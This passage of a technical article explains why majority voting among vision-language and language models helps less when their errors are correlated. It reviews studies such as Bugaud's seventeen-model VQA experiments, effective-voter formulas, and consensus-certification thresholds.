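10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

All five are right on 32.8% of the images and all wrong on 0.03%, so about one in a thousand unanimous answers is wrong.

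Now suppose all five give the same wrong answer on 10% of the images, perhaps because of a misleading background, and err independently on the rest. To remain 80% accurate overall, each must be right on 0.8 / 0.9 = 88.9% of the other images.

| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
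| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | almost 100% | 90.0% |
| Images on which all 5 agree | 32.8% | 59.9% |
| Unanimous answers of 5 that are wrong | 0.1% | 16.7% |

A majority vote of five models is still nine percentage points more accurate than a single model. But adding more models with the same weakness cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, and a unanimous answer is now wrong one time in six.

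Without labels, someone could easily confuse the group with the shared mistake with a better one. Five independent models with 90% accuracy would also agree unanimously on about 59% of the images, but almost all of their unanimous answers would be right.

### The same correlation can do more or less harm

*Trivial or impossible* led to a model in which each image has its own probability θ of being classified correctly. *Odds Law* (2026) uses the same idea to prove that, as such a voting group grows, the share of images the majority gets wrong approaches the share with θ below one half. In the example, θ is 0 on 10% of the images and 0.889 on the rest, so voting can't bring the error rate below 10%.

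If θ is always above one half, correlated errors only slow the improvement. Imagine a group of models that are always right on half of the images and right 60% of the time on the other half. Each is again 80% accurate:

| | Same mistake on 10% of images | Half of the images harder |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) between two models | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 5 | 89.0% | 84.1% |
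| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | 90.0% | 99.0% |

With five voters, the group with the lower κ is less accurate, but with 101 voters it is far more accurate. We therefore can't predict how well a vote will work from κ alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews several decades of mathematical work that reached a similar conclusion. Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can outperform the average voter even when votes are correlated, under certain conditions on the voters' accuracy and dependence. Later work found that no single number describes the effect of correlation without further assumptions about its structure.

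### Eight families and three sets of questions

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested voting among seventeen vision-language models from eight families. Five of the models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the other families have one or two models each. Bugaud calls the families architectural, but models in a family also share training data and pretraining methods, so the study can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

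The models answered 20,001 questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. A third of the questions call for a yes or no, a third for a number, and the rest for some other short answer. Ten people had answered each question, and a model can earn partial credit if only a few of them gave the same answer. Bugaud also used 5,000 questions from TextVQA, which require reading text in the picture, and 12,578 from GQA, which often require several steps, such as finding an object and comparing it with another.

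In an ordinary majority vote, every model counts equally. Bugaud's main comparison was calibrated voting, which gives a model with accuracy p a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). On VQAv2, the best model, a version of Molmo with 86.3% accuracy, gets a weight of 1.84, and the weakest, Phi-4 with 60.4%, gets 0.42. These weights would be the best possible if the models erred independently and each question had two possible answers.

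| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Majority vote | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
| Calibrated voting | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Oracle accuracy | 95.06% | 94.18% | 83.39% |
| Error correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Error correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

On VQAv2, adding sixteen models to the best one raised accuracy by only 0.41 points, less than a twentieth of the gap between the best model and the oracle. The seventeen models average about 79% accuracy. If they erred independently, even an unweighted majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

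Voting helped most on TextVQA, where the models' errors were least correlated, and was slightly worse than the best model on GQA, where errors were most correlated. Three sets of questions are too few to establish a trend, and the gap between the top two models could explain part of the pattern. The best model on GQA was three points ahead of the next best, so weaker models had more chances to outvote it, while the top two on TextVQA were only half a point apart.

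The oracle accuracies also include lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions, where any disagreement means at least one model is right. The gap between the vote and the oracle therefore overstates how much a better way of combining the answers could improve accuracy.

### Counting independent voters

A common way to express the loss from correlation is to ask how many independent voters would give an equally stable average. If n voters have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation r̄, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r̄) / n. For m independent voters it is σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

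effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r̄)

For equally accurate models whose answers are either right or wrong, r̄ equals κ. The five models with a shared mistake have an effective number of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.44), or 1.8. Adding more such models could not raise it above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.25.

This number describes how stable an average is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn against reading it as a prediction of majority-vote accuracy. Three independent models with 80% accuracy would reach 89.6% by majority vote, hardly better than the 89.0% reached by the five models that supposedly amount to 1.8 independent ones.

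Bugaud used a different measure, the participation ratio. It starts from a table of the correlations between all seventeen models. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of the variation in the models' errors belongs to each of seventeen uncorrelated patterns. In one pattern all the models may fail together, while in another the Qwen models may fail where the others succeed. The participation ratio is

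(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is 17 if all the patterns are equally strong and 1 if a single pattern accounts for all the variation. On VQAv2, the strongest pattern accounts for 58.0% of the variation and the ratio is 2.86, so Bugaud concludes that the seventeen models have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. The ratio is 3.59 on TextVQA and 2.49 on GQA.

The participation ratio is closely related to Kish's formula. The eigenvalues of a correlation table add up to n, the number of models, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, so the ratio equals n / (1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between two different models. Squaring makes a correlation between 0 and 1 smaller, so the participation ratio is higher than Kish's number. The published averages for VQAv2 imply that Kish's formula would give about 1.75. Hossain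 and colleagues report both measures, but they treat only Kish's as a count of independent voters and use the participation ratio to describe how many dimensions the errors have. The figure of "fewer than three" therefore depends on the choice of formula, although both formulas give a number far below seventeen.

Little of the loss comes from models in the same family. Only 15 of the 136 pairs of models share a family. By the same arithmetic, if those pairs had a correlation of 0.53 like the rest, the participation ratio would rise only from 2.86 to about 3.1. Most of the overlap is between models from different families, so choosing models from different families would leave most of it in place.

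Bugaud's figures don't show what causes this wider overlap. Some questions are harder for every model. On VQAv2, the partial credit also adds to the correlation, because every model is likely to lose credit when the ten people disagreed about an answer. As with wrong ImageNet labels, some of what looks like a shared weakness may come from the reference answers.

A model's errors still partly reflect its family. Bugaud clustered the models into eight groups using only their error correlations. The groups matched the real families with an adjusted Rand index of 0.42, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

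### When the majority overrules the best model

To find where voting fails, Bugaud sorted the VQAv2 questions into five tiers by whether the best model and the majority were right.

| Tier | Definition | Share of questions | Best model | Calibrated voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | All models right | 41.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Easy | Best model and majority right | 47.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
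| Misleading | Best model right, majority wrong | 2.5% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard | Best model wrong, some others right | 7.1% | 0.0% | 30.6% |
| Impossible | No model right | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 0% on the misleading tier, which Bugaud presents as the most striking finding, is true by definition because the tier contains only questions that the majority got wrong. Likewise, the best model scores 0% on the hard tier because that tier contains only questions it got wrong.

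Compared with the best model, voting loses about 2.0 percentage points of overall accuracy on the misleading questions (2.5% × 78.9%) and gains about 2.2 on the hard ones (7.1% × 30.6%). Its advantage is so small because it corrects the best model about as often as it wrongly overrules it.

Bugaud attributes the misleading tier mainly to the five Qwen2.5-VL models, whose correlated errors outvote the best model. But these five make up less than a third of the seventeen models, and even with calibrated weights based on overall accuracy, they hold only about 35% of the total vote. Their wrong answer can win only if models from other families also give it or the opposing votes are split among several answers. Bugaud does not report how often each of these happens.

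### Adjusting the vote for families

Bugaud's simplest remedy is a two-stage vote. Calibrated voting first picks one answer for each family of models, and the eight families then vote, each weighted by the accuracy of its joint answers. This raised accuracy on the misleading tier from 0% to 26.0% but lowered it on the much larger easy tier from 91.7% to 90.2%. Across VQAv2, the two-stage vote changed 1,229 answers, correcting 375 wrong ones and making 404 right ones wrong.

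Three refinements did better:

- **Sharpened family weights:** raising each family's weight to a power above 1 gives the strongest families more influence.
- **Correction for family size and quality:** a single vote divides each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4 and multiplies it by the accuracy of the family's best member. The first step cuts the weight of each Qwen2.5-VL model almost in half.
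- **Learned scoring:** a small model made of decision trees scores up to five candidate answers for each question. It considers how many models and families support an answer, how accurate they are and how far the answer leads in the vote.

The table shows the change in accuracy compared with calibrated voting, in percentage points.

| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage vote | −0.13 | −0.60 | +0.16 |
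| Two-stage vote with sharpened weights | +0.49 | −0.60 | +0.25 |
| Correction for family size and quality | +0.17 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Learned scoring | +0.68 | +0.61 | +2.45 |

The two-stage vote does badly on TextVQA because it gives several Qwen2.5-VL models, which are the best at reading text, only one vote between them. This gives more influence to weak models such as Phi-4, which is only 46.4% accurate on TextVQA. It can still make sense to give correlated models a large share of the vote if they are right often enough.

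Learned scoring worked best on all three sets, and a version with twelve models reached 87.83% on VQAv2's official test questions. But on the original questions it closed only about an eighth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on VQAv2 and GQA, and about a third on TextVQA. It also needs questions with known answers for training, and the simpler methods need them to set their weights, which depend on each model's accuracy. Bugaud calculated the weights for the two-stage vote from the evaluation questions, which may make the two-stage vote's results slightly optimistic.

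Using fewer models worked about as well as some of these corrections. A calibrated vote among eight models, the best from each family, scored 86.63% on VQAv2, compared with 86.70% for all seventeen, and the two groups tied on GQA. A vote among four models from four families scored 87.19%, the same as the sharpened two-stage vote with all seventeen. Bugaud blames the drop in accuracy from four models to seventeen on redundancy within families. Weak models may also have contributed, because two of the seventeen are only about 60% accurate on VQAv2.

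Improving one model doesn't always help the group either. *SpecLook* (2026) studied two multimodal models on 6,294 questions. When the second model received the same view of the image as the first, its error rate fell from 18.7% to 15.5%, while the first model's stayed the same. But the correlation between their errors rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the share of questions that both got wrong rose by 0.41 points, which lowered oracle accuracy by the same amount. Because the architectures stayed the same, the extra overlap came from what the models saw. For pairs of image classifiers, too, a weaker partner with different errors sometimes helped more than a stronger one with similar errors.

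### When consensus certifies an answer

Consensus is the strongest evidence of correctness when wrong answers are unlikely to coincide. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) states this as a precise condition. Let c be the share of votes for the correct answer, and suppose no wrong answer gets more than 1/L of the remaining votes. A wrong answer's share of all votes is then at most (1 − c) / L, which can't exceed 1/L, so any answer with a share above 1/L must be correct.

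For example, if the most popular wrong answer never gets more than a third of the wrong votes, L is 3. An answer with six of seventeen votes then has 35% of the vote, just over a third, so it must be right even though eleven models chose other answers. If all the wrong votes can go to the same answer, L is 1 and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so L is always 1. Agreement alone can therefore never certify an answer to the yes-or-no questions, which make up a third of VQAv2. More options help only if the models' wrong answers spread across them, and on MMStar's four-option questions they mostly did not.

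Khanbayov and Kurban took votes from one model at a time rather than from a group. They showed the model eight charts of the same data, which differed in features such as colours, fonts and plotting software, and counted its eight answers as votes. A program generated the charts, so they knew the exact answer to every question. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and one InternVL2 model, each on 1,050 questions.

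When the most common answer was wrong, most of the wrong votes usually went to a few answers. For questions without a numerical answer, the median L was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2, so the certification threshold was 75% of the votes for the Qwen models and 67% for InternVL2. In 27–31% of these cases, all the wrong votes went to one answer, so no threshold would have worked.

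These medians can't serve as safe thresholds, because about half of the cases have a lower L and need a higher threshold. Calculating L also requires the correct answers. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on generated charts and applying the resulting threshold to charts without labels, but they have not tested this on real charts. It would work only if the model's wrong answers are as widely spread on real charts as on generated ones.

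Agreement was still a useful signal, as the models were right 86–92% of the time where it was highest. Taking the most common answer, or the median for numbers, across the eight drawings was 5.5 to 6.1 points more accurate than using one drawing, whereas asking a model eight times about the same drawing changed its accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Changing the plotting software caused the most disagreement, more than twice as much as any other change. Redrawing can therefore expose errors that a model would repeat on a single drawing, but not errors it makes on every drawing.

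Training a model on its own consensus can make such mistakes more stable. Khanbayov and Kurban trained the larger Qwen model to reproduce its most common answers, without giving it the correct ones. In all five runs, its answers agreed with each other more often on types of chart left out of the training, but its accuracy on single drawings of those charts fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points. Other researchers had improved models with a similar method on natural images, so the result may depend on how often the original consensus is right.

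### Confident in the same wrong answer

Measuring each model's confidence could help identify when a minority of models is right. *Diversity Matters* (2026) shows that if the weaker models in a group make the same mistakes, the accuracy of a vote falls towards theirs. It proposes choosing one model's answer for each question based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions. This assumes that the model with the least spread is the most likely to be right.

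That assumption can fail for several models at once. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much a model's predictions changed. Among the questions where predictions changed least, Zhang found 11 that two Qwen models and LLaVA-1.5 all answered wrongly with high confidence. In the six examples shown, each model was more than 99% confident, even when denying that a clearly visible object was there. Neither voting nor comparing confidence would have corrected these answers.

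Eleven questions are only an illustration. Two of the three models come from the same developer, and many of the questions have only two possible answers, so models that get them wrong must agree. But another test suggests a possible common cause. On 83 pictures where blurring barely affected one of the Qwen models, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the features from each of six models' image encoders. The classifiers could tell blurred pictures from sharp ones 72–79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, yet the models' top predictions changed on only 2–11% of these pictures. The encoders' features contained information about the blur, but the rest of each model mostly did not use it. All six encoders are ViTs, so the experiment doesn't show whether models with CNN encoders would behave the same way.

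Text-only language models have similar problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that panels almost never chose a wrong answer unanimously in competition mathematics, but did so on 3.0% of the questions in a graduate-level science test and 14.3% in a broad knowledge test. When four models agreed on a science question, they were right only 76.9% of the time. More accurate models can also share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models with 91–93% accuracy, compared with 0.20 among five weaker ones. Adding the five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised Kish's effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.
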